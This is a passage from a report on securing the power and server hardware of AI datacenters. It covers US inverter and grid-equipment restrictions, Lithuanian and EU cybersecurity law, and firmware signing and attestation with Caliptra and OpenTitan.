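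The listing bars only new inverter models. Owners can keep the inverters they have, and sellers can still import models that the FCC authorised before the listing. An AI company that orders a battery in 2027 could therefore still receive one with foreign inverters. The listing's effect will grow as makers replace their old models.

The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, revised the definition three weeks later. Under the version that the FCC (2026) adopted on August 20, an inverter falls under the listing only if it meets both of these conditions:

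1. It turns direct current into alternating current and is meant to work in parallel with the utility grid, supplying the same loads and sometimes sending power to the grid.
2. It contains, or can accept, a component for remote communication, control, sensing, data collection or monitoring, whether wired or wireless.

The first condition excluded inverters that cannot connect to the grid. The department reasoned that if one fails, the effects are only local and the owner can usually manage them. This is sensible if the aim is to protect the national grid. But on a campus that runs on its own generators, a local failure could shut down the whole datacenter.

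The second condition now explicitly includes Ethernet. The July text referred to WiFi, cellular, Bluetooth "or other similar connection", so a maker could have argued that an Ethernet cable was not similar. The new text also covers an inverter with an empty slot for a network card, so makers can't avoid the listing by selling the card separately. But it applies equally to an inverter wired only to a controller on the same site and to one that is always connected to its manufacturer's cloud.

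The revised test for "foreign-produced" is mostly about manufacturing. An inverter counts as domestic if its maker builds it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% for deliveries from 2029. Suppose a factory in Texas builds an inverter from $7,000 of American parts and $3,000 of imported ones. Its domestic content is 70%, so it passes if delivered in 2028 but fails if delivered in 2029.

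An inverter also counts as domestic if it qualifies for a US manufacturing tax credit, which excludes products made with material assistance from certain foreign entities. The cost test has no such exclusion, and firmware adds little or nothing to the cost of the parts, so a US-made inverter could pass the test while running firmware that a Chinese company wrote and signed.

Foreign makers can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which exempts a device from the listing. During that review, officials can ask who signs the firmware and who can access the inverter remotely. Those questions address the danger the agencies described much more directly than the cost of the components does.

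### How a ban can block patches

Manufacturers can normally make limited changes to an authorised device, including some firmware updates, without applying for a new authorisation. The FCC calls these permissive changes and prohibits them for equipment on the Covered List, including units it authorised before the listing. An American company might not be able to take over the repairs, because the devices may accept only firmware signed by the original supplier. The ban was meant to protect owners from a foreign supplier, but without an exception it would have left them with every flaw the supplier had not yet fixed.

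The FCC issued a waiver on the same day as the listing. Until January 1, 2029, it lets makers update the software and firmware of previously authorised inverters if the update reduces harm to US consumers. A security patch clearly qualifies, but an update that only adds a feature seems less likely to.

The waiver also lets a foreign supplier that cannot sell new models keep sending firmware to its old ones. The agencies consider this dangerous, because a hostile supplier could use an update to disable the devices. The waiver is the right choice for accidental flaws, which are far more common than sabotage. As long as a supplier holds the only signing key, the FCC can't cut it off without also losing its patches.

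The waiver's end date is a problem for long-lived equipment. An inverter installed in mid-2026 with a 15-year working life would run until 2041, but the waiver would permit updates only for its first two and a half years. The FCC (2026) has proposed writing its earlier waivers for such changes into its permanent rules, and took comments until September 21. It drafted the proposal before it listed inverters, when it was mainly concerned with drones and routers, so inverter owners can't yet rely on it.

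### Executive Order 14421

On August 26, 2026, President Trump signed a broader measure, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The bulk-power system consists of the large power stations and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. The order is now Executive Order 14421, but some documents still use the White House's original number, 14420, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026).

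The order deals with firmware much more directly than the FCC listing does. The government can object to a purchase because of the equipment itself or a critical component, software, firmware, digital service, maintenance service or remote-access capability that comes with it. It could therefore object to a battery from an allied country if a Chinese company wrote the battery's firmware or operated its cloud service.

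The order blocks a transaction only after the Secretary of Energy has made two findings, although headlines described it as a ban. The first is that the equipment, or one of those associated parts or services, comes from someone under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity". The second is that the transaction poses an undue risk, for example of sabotage, unauthorised access or supply disruption, or an unacceptable risk to national security. Only transactions that began after August 26 can be blocked this way.

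The definition of a Covered Foreign Entity refers to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and lets the Secretary add others. Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), by the security consultant Patrick Miller, noted in September that the Department of Energy (DOE) had not yet said which countries or companies it would treat this way.

The Secretary can also license a purchase, approve it on conditions, or put trusted vendors on a pre-qualified list. One condition could be that the maker's remote link stays disconnected. For a large battery, meeting that condition could be much cheaper than finding another supplier.

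The order may have a gap of its own because it defines "foreign-produced" as "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States". Under a literal reading, a battery system with final assembly in the United States would fall outside the order even if all its firmware came from China. However, the order prohibits transactions designed to evade it, and DOE can clarify the definition in its rules. Miller lists this definition among the most important open questions.

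#### Equipment already installed

The order also applies to equipment that owners installed before August 26. After making the required findings, the Secretary can set conditions on its use, maintenance and updating, and can order owners to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove it. Before ordering any of those four steps, the Secretary must consider reliability, safety, the supply of secure replacements and the continuity of essential services.

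DOE asked the industry in September how to use this power. It asked whether owners keep records of each device's maker, country of manufacture, firmware version, remote-access routes and replacement time, and what is usually missing from those records. The answers matter because owners can't isolate a connection they don't know about.

DOE also asked about alternatives to removal, including separating networks, restricting access, holding spare parts and replacing the firmware. Replacement firmware would often need the maker's signature, so restricting access is more realistic for most equipment. DOE would still have to ensure that its conditions on updates did not block security patches.

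#### The status of the rules

The order gave DOE 120 days, until December 24, 2026, to publish rules. In *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026), DOE promised "a predictable path forward" for both existing equipment and new purchases. The comment period ended on October 9, and buyers were still waiting for the rules in early December.

A similar order from May 2020 immediately banned buying or installing certain equipment from foreign adversaries, but its scope was unclear and the government never fully implemented it, according to projectfinance.law's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*. The 2026 order avoids part of that confusion by requiring a finding first, but buyers still can't tell which purchases the Secretary will object to.

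### Does a UPS in a datacenter count?

An ordinary UPS falls outside the FCC listing. It meets the FCC's second condition because it contains an inverter and often a network card, but it does not meet the first because it supplies the servers connected to it and does not send power back to the grid.

Some newer UPS systems can help steady the grid. The inverter in such a system probably meets both conditions if the system sends battery power to the grid, but probably doesn't if the system only switches the servers to battery power for a few minutes so that the site draws less electricity.

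The executive order is harder to interpret, but the better reading is that it leaves out a UPS that only protects servers. Its list of equipment includes "uninterruptible power supply systems supporting critical infrastructure", which seems to cover a datacenter's UPS because the US government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. But the list gives examples of items used in the bulk-power system's "substations, control rooms, or power generating stations", and a server hall is none of these. The order also excludes local distribution and items with broader uses that are unrelated to its security concerns.

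Government limits may cover some UPS units at a large AI campus. Some campuses have their own high-voltage substations or power stations, where a UPS keeps the control equipment running during a fault. DOE could treat these UPS units as part of the bulk-power system, particularly if the substation matters to the surrounding grid.

| Equipment | FCC listing | Executive Order 14421 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UPS for servers | No | Probably not |
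| UPS that can send power to the grid | Probably, if it is a new foreign-produced model | Unclear |
| UPS for the controls of a high-voltage substation | No, if it is an ordinary UPS | Probably |
| Inverter in a grid-connected campus battery | Yes, if it is a new foreign-produced model that can communicate | Possibly, depending on DOE's rules |
| Server or AI accelerator | No | No |

Even if DOE decided that the order covered datacenter UPS units, it would have to make the required findings before blocking a purchase. Schneider is French and Vertiv is American, so their units would risk being blocked mainly if a critical part, the firmware or a related service came from a Covered Foreign Entity. Neither measure would have required anyone to fix the flaws in Smart-UPS units or Vertiv's network cards, and neither covers the servers, where an intruder could steal a model's weights. The Chip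 Security Act concerns tracking exported chips rather than checking imported hardware.

### The plan to restrict optical transceivers

The US government has considered extending its restrictions further into the datacenter. Optical transceivers are small plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light and back, so that servers and switches can exchange data over optical fibre. Large AI clusters need huge numbers of them.

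Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported on August 4, 2026, that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceivers. The sources said the ban was meant to prevent Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting datacenters, according to Schuman (2026) in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*. Officials hoped to put the ban into effect that year, but the sources warned that the government might change or abandon it.

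Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026) quotes Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, who says transceivers "definitely pose a risk". Schuman's analysts also considered the concern valid, though hypothetical for now. A transceiver has a small controller with its own firmware, and everything sent over its link passes through it, so a malicious one could interrupt or corrupt traffic. Stealing data would be harder because a transceiver normally has no separate connection to its maker, so the data would have to leave through the datacenter's own network, where a firewall might stop it. If data is encrypted before it reaches the transceiver, the transceiver can't read it but can still drop it.

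Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in Kwon's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (2026). Science and Technology Daily's *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder* (2026) argued that US firms could not replace that volume within 12 to 24 months. The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry, so it has an incentive to stress the cost of a ban, but the market share makes a serious shortage plausible. Buyers would also have to check non-Chinese suppliers' products, since some contain Chinese components. Chinese makers, in turn, depend on foreign companies for some of the most advanced parts.

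The FCC tightened its authorisation rules in September but left transceivers out, as Kwon reported on September 14, citing the South China Morning Post, and Lee and Cheng reported a day later in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (2026). The new rules took effect on September 8, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* (2026). They close what the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) describes as a loophole for component parts. A maker on the Covered List could not get its own devices authorised, but other companies could use its chips or modules in theirs. The FCC now refuses to authorise devices that contain certain "logic-bearing" hardware from listed companies.

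The omission does not mean that the FCC has judged Chinese transceivers safe. The September rules concern parts from companies on the list, while the reported ban would have applied to Chinese transceivers in general. In *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (September 2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects any such ban to come through the Covered List, as the inverter restrictions did. It also notes that the US military added at least one major transceiver producer to its list of Chinese military companies in June. By early December, there was no public sign of an FCC ban on transceivers.

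### Lithuania's limit on remote control

Lithuania restricts remote connections instead of the hardware. In November 2024 its parliament voted to ban remote control of solar plants, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts by companies from hostile states, including China. The ban has applied to new installations since May 1, 2025, and owners of existing ones had until May 1, 2026, to comply.

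An owner can keep a Chinese inverter if its maker cannot operate it from abroad. One way to arrange this is to put a locally managed controller between the inverter and the internet, so that every command comes from the owner or a trusted contractor. This costs much less than replacing the inverter and directly addresses the danger of a supplier switching off many sites at once.

The Chinese maker still writes and signs the firmware, even if a Lithuanian technician installs it. Lithuania's approach therefore works better against a stolen vendor account or a supplier that misuses its cloud service than against a supplier that hides malicious code in an update.

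The 100-kilowatt threshold spares households the cost of compliance, but small systems add up. If 30,000 homes each had a 10-kilowatt inverter from the same maker, that maker could affect up to 300 megawatts, or about 15% of Lithuania's peak demand of roughly 2,000 megawatts. An AI campus would gain little from the exemption because its batteries would be far above the threshold.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

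The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers from any country. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network, including servers, UPS network cards and inverters. If a product needs its maker's cloud service to perform one of its functions, the Act treats that service as part of the product, so the maker has to secure both the device and the service.

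| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| June 11, 2026 | Rules for the organisations that assess products |
| September 11, 2026 | Duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | Most other duties, including security updates |

A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties already apply, and they cover products sold before the Act took effect.

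The Act's reporting requirement could have helped operators with the AMI server flaw, because the public learned almost nothing about the attacks when CISA listed the flaw as exploited. Under the Act, a maker that knew more would have to tell the authorities and warn affected customers. But the reporting deadline starts only when the maker becomes aware of an attack, and attacks on BMCs can go unnoticed for months.

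The rules on updates will apply to products placed on the market from December 11, 2027. Makers will have to provide free security updates without delay during a support period, which must normally last at least five years and reflect how long customers can expect to use the product. They must also keep an SBOM, a list of components that would help a server maker quickly check whether its products contained a faulty one, like the old web server in AMI's firmware.

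The rule does not define "without delay" as a number of days, so it is hard to say whether Lenovo's 37-day wait for its AMI fix would have broken it. The support period may also end before an owner replaces the device. If a maker supported a UPS for ten years and the owner kept it for fifteen, it could go without patches for the last five. Schneider has already told some owners of phased-out Smart-UPS models to buy replacements.

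The Act calls for makers to turn on automatic security updates where appropriate and let users opt out. It does not call for this in professional networks and industrial equipment, where an unplanned restart could do more harm than a short delay in updating. Datacenter operators can therefore still test an update on a few machines first.

None of this limits a supplier's control over firmware, so a hostile supplier could meet every update requirement and still send malicious firmware. Lithuania's law addresses part of that risk, so the two measures work better together than alone.

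While the EU was drafting the Act, many security experts objected to the 24-hour deadline. Their 2023 open letter warned that governments would collect details of unfixed flaws, which spies or thieves could exploit. Lawmakers kept the deadline but let the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries on security grounds. A delay means fewer people see the details early, though the first team still has to protect that information.

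Makers also complained about the cost. The European Commission estimated, when it proposed the law in 2022, that compliance would cost up to €29 billion and that fewer incidents would save €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The Commission was defending its own proposal, and the cost of attacks that won't happen is very hard to estimate. But even if the savings were a fifth of the lower figure, or €36 billion a year, they would exceed the compliance costs.

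### Objections to the US measures

US manufacturers have mainly asked for clearer rules. Bridget Bartol of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association told Utility Dive that the executive order could confuse the market (*Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, 2026). Bartol expected particular trouble with software, because it is unclear when a covered foreign entity has "designed and developed" it. For example, an American company might hire Chinese programmers or build its firmware on open-source code with contributors in dozens of countries.

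The industry also objects to judging equipment's risk by its country of origin. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reported that companies supported the goal of a secure grid but wanted limits based on what equipment does and can do. The cases so far mostly support their position. A remote attacker has nothing to control in a plain transformer from China but could switch off the outlets of an American PDU with a badly designed cloud service.

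Governments still have some reason to consider a product's origin. A customs officer can check where a factory is but cannot read millions of lines of firmware, and a supplier can change that firmware the day after an inspection. A government can also put legal pressure on a company in its territory, which no test of the device would reveal. It is therefore reasonable to inspect a product more closely because of its origin, but origin is a poor substitute for inspecting it, especially in the FCC's listing, which applies the same restriction to suppliers from allied and rival countries.

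Lawyers expect the order to make power projects slower and more expensive, according to Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos*. Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) adds that the order does not specify whether owners will get compensation or extra time if they must remove equipment. Jones Day's *Federal Actions Banning Foreign Grid Equipment Cause Uncertainty for Energy Infrastructure Projects* (2026) warns that developers must deal with the FCC's inverter listing at the same time.

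These delays would come at a bad time for AI companies that need new grid connections. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, expected US electric utilities to invest $1.1 trillion from 2025 to 2029, or $220 billion a year, up from $130 billion a year from 2015 to 2024. China makes at least 80% of the world's supply of some of the equipment, including lithium-ion battery cells, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Utility Dive.

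The government considers that dependence a reason to act. The order warns that a trade dispute could cut off the supply, and the FCC listing gives a similar reason. The risk is serious, but blocking imports before other factories are ready would cause some of the same shortage sooner. The requirement to consider whether secure replacements exist should limit the damage for installed equipment. The order has no equivalent requirement for new purchases, although the Secretary can license them.

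The order has some support outside government. SAFE, a US group that campaigns for energy security, called it "an important and overdue step" and asked DOE for a clear, targeted process based on risk. Utilities have been cautious in public, and the Edison Electric Institute said utilities would work with DOE to keep electricity reliable and affordable.

Large batteries and transformers take a long time to arrive, so buyers can't wait for every question to be settled. The law firm Pillsbury advises developers and operators to start mapping their suppliers and installed equipment now, and to agree in their contracts who will pay for delays or replacements.

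## Secure firmware from build to boot: Caliptra and attestation

A law or a contract can require a supplier to release patches, but the operator still has to check whether a patch is genuine and whether its servers are running it. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-193, 2018) divide this work into protection, which blocks unauthorised changes to firmware; detection, which finds changes that got through; and recovery, which restores a good version.

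Suppliers use the guidelines to grade their products. According to AMI, a "protected" platform blocks changes but may be unable to repair itself, while a "recoverable" one can detect damage and undo it. A "resilient" platform blocks changes and can also detect and undo damage. A machine earns a grade only if every critical device in it meets the standard.

The guidelines mostly cover what happens once an update reaches the device. NIST has a separate framework for the earlier work of writing and building software, and published a draft revision of it in December 2025.

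### From source code to signed update

Suppose a server maker fixes a flaw in its BMC firmware. An engineer writes the fix, and a colleague reviews every changed line before it goes into the product. The review catches honest mistakes and makes it hard for one employee to insert malicious code unnoticed. Two employees working together could still do it, and reviewers also miss flaws, such as the EDK II flaw that sat in public code for 18 years.

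The company then compiles the source code into a firmware file. An intruder on the build server could add malicious code after the review, much as attackers did at SolarWinds. The defence is a reproducible build, in which the same source code and tools always produce the same file, byte for byte. A second machine, preferably at another organisation, repeats the build, and any difference between the two files may indicate tampering. Many builds differ for innocent reasons, such as a compiler that writes the current time into the file, so engineers have to remove those variations first.

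The build also produces an SBOM. The supplier can check it for known flaws before release, and the operator can search it again whenever someone announces a new flaw. An independent auditor then looks for mistakes that the supplier's staff missed or did not want to find.

The firmware is then signed. The signing key should be kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs files but never releases the key. This prevents the kind of theft that happened at MSI, where thieves copied the key along with the company's files. Two employees have to approve each signature, so one bribed or careless person can't sign a false update alone. Both may still approve the wrong file if an intruder has swapped it, so they should first compare its hash with that of the second build.

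Finally, the operator installs the update in stages. With 10,000 servers, it might update 100, wait three days, update 1,000 more and then do the rest. If the update disables every server it reaches, the operator loses the first 100, or 1% of the fleet. Staging doesn't catch malicious code that activates at a later date.

### On the device

The server checks the firmware file's signature when the file arrives and again at startup. These checks stop an attacker who has altered the file on its way from the supplier if the signature covers all the code the server will run, which it did not in Supermicro's early checks.

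Rollback protection uses a counter in the device's fuses to block older releases with known flaws. Each release carries a security version number, and the device rejects any release whose number is below the counter. The number of fuses limits how many times the counter can advance. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust described below, requires room for at least 64 steps, or about four a year for a device in service for 15 years. Suppliers therefore advance the counter only for serious fixes, and until they do, an attacker can install any older release with the same security version number.

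All of this is protection. Detection depends largely on attestation, which reveals servers that missed the update and servers running something nobody approved.

For recovery, the device needs a known good copy of its firmware, either stored where ordinary software can't change it or supplied by a trusted component. It loads that copy if the main one fails its check. This repairs deliberate damage and the more common damage from a power cut during an update. The supplier should update the backup before advancing the rollback counter, because the device will reject a backup whose version number is lower than the counter.

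### Caliptra's boot stages

Caliptra is a design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into processors, accelerators, network cards and drives. Microsoft, Google, AMD and NVIDIA founded the project and published it in October 2022, according to slides from the chip-design conference Hot Chips (2023). The project began at the Open Compute Project (OCP), where datacenter companies share hardware designs, and the open-hardware group CHIPS Alliance now hosts the code. Anyone can read both the circuit design and the firmware.

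The Caliptra 2.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025) gives the block's size as about a quarter of a square millimetre. The block creates its identity in under 200 milliseconds, so the security needs very little space or time. Building it into the main chip also makes tampering harder. With a separate security chip, someone who can open the server may be able to attach a device to the wires between the two chips and defeat the checks.

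Caliptra starts in three stages:

1. The **ROM** is code that the factory fixes permanently in the chip. It checks and measures the next stage.
2. The **first mutable code** is a small program that measures the runtime firmware and starts it.
3. The **runtime firmware** keeps running and handles requests from the rest of the chip, for example to record a measurement or sign a report.

Measuring a program means computing its hash before running it and recording the result. This record identifies what ran, even if a signature check allowed a program that it should have rejected.

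The ROM's signature check avoids several mistakes made in earlier products. It first compares the supplier's public keys with hashes in the fuses and confirms that the key in use has not been revoked. It then verifies the signatures over a table of contents before using that table to check the two later stages. An attacker could write a false table on the old Supermicro BMCs, but here a false table would fail the signature check. The fuses also cover several supplier keys, so a supplier whose key is stolen can revoke it and sign with the next one, an option that Boot Guard's fuses did not give MSI.

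Caliptra 2.0 firmware carries two kinds of signature, one based on elliptic curves and one designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker would have to forge both, so a weakness in one method would not be enough. This is useful now that AI systems are finding new attacks on cryptography.

The main chip's own firmware also starts in stages, each of which sends Caliptra the hash of the next stage before running it. In the original "passive" mode, Caliptra only records those hashes. Version 2.0 added a "subsystem" mode in which Caliptra also authorises the main chip's firmware. A component such as the BMC can send the firmware to the chip at each startup. An intruder in the BMC could then stop the chip from starting by sending nothing, but could not substitute other firmware without valid signatures.

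### Keys that depend on the firmware

Every chip with Caliptra has its own secret random number, set during manufacturing. At a cold start, the hardware uses this number to derive the chip's permanent identity, then clears the number from working memory. The chip's maker signs a certificate for that identity.

From there, each stage combines the secret it has received with the hash of the next program. In simplified form:

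**next secret = HMAC(current secret, H(next program))**

H is the hash function, and HMAC is a standard one-way function that mixes a secret with other data. The actual calculation for the first mutable code also includes the owner's key and whether the chip's debugging access is open. Each stage derives a key pair from the new secret and signs a certificate containing the new public key and the measured hash. It then passes the new secret to the next stage but keeps its own hidden.

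Changing one byte of the runtime firmware therefore gives it a different key. The altered firmware can't sign as the genuine version because it never had that version's secret, and it can't compute the earlier secret from its own because HMAC is one-way. Patching also changes the key, so an attacker who extracts the flawed version's key can't use it to impersonate the fixed version.

The firmware also never handles the private keys directly. According to the Hot Chips slides, it can have the hardware sign the record of measurements, but it can't select the key or alter the record.

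The factory is the weak point, because someone who copied a chip's secret number there could impersonate the chip later. To prevent this, CHIPS Alliance lets the owner burn additional random numbers into the fuses when the chip arrives, which gives it a new identity that the thief can't calculate. The owner has to do this over a connection that nobody can intercept, or the thief could register a false identity in its place.

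### How one changed byte shows up in a report

Caliptra keeps its measurements in 32 special registers. Software cannot write a value into one. The only permitted change is to "extend" it, which wolfSSL's *Caliptra* describes as hashing the register's current contents together with the new measurement:

**new = H(old || H(image))**

The symbol || means joining two values end to end. A real register holds 384 bits, which is too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash. It treats the data as one long number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder as two digits. Each firmware image is three bytes long, with each byte written as a two-digit number.

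The register starts at 00. The device boots version 1, whose bytes are 52 17 88.

- H(521788) = 25
- new = H(00 || 25) = H(0025) = 25

It then updates to version 2, with bytes 30 45 61, without restarting.

- H(304561) = 78
- new = H(25 || 78) = H(2578) = 56

The operator's verifier, a program on another machine, has a list of approved hashes that includes 25 and 78. It repeats the calculation to get the expected value, 56.

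Now suppose that an attacker with stolen signing keys has changed the middle byte of version 2 from 45 to 46.

- H(304661) = 81
- new = H(25 || 81) = H(2581) = 59

The device reports its register value, 59, along with a log of what it loaded. If the log lists 25 and 81, it matches the register, but the verifier rejects the report because 81 is not on the approved list. If the attacker edits the log to read 25 and 78, the verifier calculates 56 and rejects the report because 56 does not match 59. The log does not need protection, because any false entry would make the calculated value differ from the register.

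Loading the genuine version 2 afterwards doesn't hide what happened, because the register becomes H(59 || 78) = H(5978) = 61, which still isn't 56, and only a restart clears it.

With the toy hash, about one altered image in 97 would match by chance. SHA-384, the hash Caliptra uses, has about 4 × 10^115 possible results, so nobody can expect to find a match by trial and error.

Real registers also include other details, such as the manifest that describes the firmware. For each of its own later stages, Caliptra keeps one register for what is running now and another for everything that has run since the last cold start. The cumulative register is useful when firmware is updated without a restart. If version B has a serious flaw, a device that went from A to B to C may still carry damage from B, even though it now runs the same version as one that went straight from A to C. The cumulative register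 differs between the two, so the operator can restart just the devices that ran B.

### Asking for the report

The verifier and the device need a common language, and in servers this is increasingly the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). The industry body DMTF publishes the standard. An exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and cryptographic methods.
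2. The device sends its certificates, and the verifier checks that they lead back to a company it trusts.
3. The verifier sends a new random number, called a nonce.
4. The device returns its measurements with a signature that covers the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with its reference values.

As in a location check, the new number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. Another processor on the chip can handle the exchange and use Caliptra only for the signature. In many servers, the BMC relays the messages. A compromised BMC can withhold a report but can't forge one, so an operator should treat a missing report as a failed one.

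The supplier usually provides the reference values in a signed list of hashes of its firmware releases. The operator can also hash a firmware file it has tested, or build the firmware from source and hash the result. Only building from source gives the operator a reason to trust the values that doesn't depend on the supplier's word, and it requires access to the code and a reproducible build.

A practice guide from NIST describes how buyers of laptops and servers can check that the hardware components inside are the ones that left the factory, using information that the maker stored in each device. This can expose a swapped part, but the buyer again relies on the maker for the reference values.

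A whole BMC image has one hash, which changes whenever any program inside it does. At OCP's October 2026 summit, engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense were due to present a method that measures each software package separately and lists the packages in a public log that nobody can alter undetected (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). An operator could then see which package changed. If the supplier gave one customer a special version, it would either appear in the log or be missing from it.

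Operators also want devices to carry certificates from the operator as well as the supplier. Google and AMD engineers have written a specification for this. It works today through messages that each supplier defines, and OCP hopes to add it to SPDM 1.5.

### A second signature from the owner

With ordinary signed firmware, the supplier decides what runs. Caliptra's design also calls for the owner's signature. If the chip has fuses for the owner's key and the owner has set them, the ROM rejects firmware unless both parties have signed it. Then neither a thief with the supplier's key nor a supplier under government orders can install firmware without the owner's signature.

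The fuses are optional. Without them, Caliptra accepts whichever owner key comes with the firmware at startup, so an attacker with the supplier's key could add their own owner key. The attestation report would include that unfamiliar key, so the operator would learn of the attack but not prevent it.

This arrangement gives the owner a veto over updates. It doesn't let the owner repair a flaw while the supplier delays, because the owner's version would lack the supplier's signature. The veto protects against harmful updates only if the owner checks each file before signing it. The owner also has to keep its signing key safe, because losing it would prevent the owner from installing patches.

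OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that Google developed with the nonprofit lowRISC and other partners, gives owners more control. The chip's maker sets the ROM code and signs a second layer called the ROM extension. That layer checks the next stage against the owner's keys instead of the maker's, according to a copy of the documentation at Open Secura. An owner can write, sign and repair everything above the extension without anyone else's approval. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) presents this as a way to move away from joint signing and let owners set their own update schedule.

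The chip can change hands. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes the steps:

1. The new owner creates keys and gives the public halves to the current owner.
2. The current owner signs them.
3. The chip restarts with a request to transfer ownership and checks that signature before accepting the new keys.

According to OpenTitan, the chip doesn't accept a new owner in its normal locked state. The current owner can unlock it for one endorsed successor or for anyone. A transfer that goes badly wrong can leave the chip with no owner, and an outside party then has to rescue it.

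Owners of OpenTitan chips still depend on the maker for the ROM and its extension. The maker can also endorse a new owner, although the project expects this to be rare. For a buyer who considers the maker hostile, OpenTitan narrows the problem to a small layer of public code and whether the factory built the published design.

The Open Compute Project (OCP) has written a similar procedure for other datacenter devices. Under its definitions, the vendor is the primary signer of the firmware as delivered, and the buyer then takes ownership of the device.

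| | Ordinary signed firmware | Caliptra with owner fuses | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier install firmware alone? | Yes | No | Only the ROM extension |
| Can the owner block an update? | Only by not installing it | Yes, by not signing | Yes, above the extension |
| Can the owner install its own fix? | No | No | Yes, above the extension |
| What a thief needs for a false update | Supplier's key | Both keys | Owner's key, or the maker's for the extension |

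Caliptra's arrangement is probably safer for most operators, because few besides the largest cloud companies have the staff to maintain security firmware, and a poor repair could do more harm than a late patch.

### Outside audits

An owner's signature on firmware gives more assurance if an independent reviewer has read the code. OCP started its S.A.F.E. programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) in 2023 to provide such reviews. A device maker picks a reviewer from an approved list. According to Keysight, one of the reviewers, the maker typically provides source code, build files, design documents and a threat model, which describes the attacks the device should withstand. The maker gets a detailed report, and OCP publishes a short one.

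The short report includes the hash of the firmware that the reviewer examined, so operators can use it as a reference value. Otherwise, a supplier could send the reviewer one version and its customers another. For later releases, the reviewer can examine only what has changed. This makes frequent reviews affordable, which matters because an audit of last year's firmware provides little assurance about this year's.

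A device with serious weaknesses could carry the S.A.F.E. logo, so buyers have to read the reviewer's report to learn how secure a device is. NCC Group, another reviewer, states that nobody passes or fails a S.A.F.E. review, yet Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* promises makers that their device will become an "approved product" once the reviewer submits the report. The maker also chooses the reviewer, which gives reviewers some reason to be lenient.

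In its first years, the programme defined how to review a device but not what the device had to do. OCP filled that gap in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D., a set of requirements for specific types of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

Caliptra itself went through an early S.A.F.E. review. Microsoft set the test objectives, and NCC Group (2023) examined the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware for ways to bypass the firmware check or falsify measurements. NCC found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team fixed before the report was published. Engineers from Microsoft, Google, AMD and NVIDIA had designed this code specifically for security, so the firmware in an ordinary power controller would probably do worse in a similar review.

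### What companies have deployed

OpenTitan has been in Chromebooks since March 2026, in a chip from the Taiwanese manufacturer Nuvoton. Google said then that it expected to deploy the chip in its datacenters later that year, but by early December it had not announced doing so. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a November study by researchers with ties to Google and Caliptra, still gave Chromebooks as the example of OpenTitan in use.

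Caliptra's adoption is harder to establish because nobody has published a count of the servers that have it. Google and Microsoft have committed to putting it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server processors. MacDonald and colleagues describe it as in production in datacenter chips but name no product. The security chip company Axiado announced in 2023 that it was adding Caliptra 1.0 to its server control chip, which it planned to launch in 2024. ASPEED's AST2700, the successor to a very common BMC chip, also includes Caliptra, according to the *AST2700 Enablement Guide*.

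NVIDIA helped found Caliptra and contributed to the specification, but this doesn't show that its current accelerators use it. An AI operator should ask, by model number, whether each chip does. A chip with Caliptra 1.0 lacks the subsystem added in version 2.0. If the operator hasn't set the owner fuses, the supplier alone still decides what runs.

### What attestation misses

A correct attestation report identifies the firmware but does not show that it is free of flaws. In early 2025, a server with the flawed version of AMI's BMC code could have produced a correct report, because that was the version its maker had released. Yeoh's 2018 summary of the cloud companies' position treats the integrity and quality of firmware as equally important, but attestation covers only integrity.

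The measurement is also taken only when the program starts. If an attacker later exploits a flaw to run code in the program's memory, without loading a new image, the hash stays the same and the device keeps sending good reports. A restart clears the attacker's code from memory, which is one reason to restart machines that may have been attacked.

As with the H20, attestation can't show whether the supplier itself is trustworthy, because harmful code in its official firmware would pass the check. The owner's signature, a build from source and an outside audit each offer a chance to catch such code, but only if someone reads the code closely enough to notice it.

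Attestation also covers only devices that support it. Caliptra's list of intended devices includes BMCs, memory modules and power supplies inside the server, but not the UPS units, cooling controllers or battery inverters that could shut a campus down.

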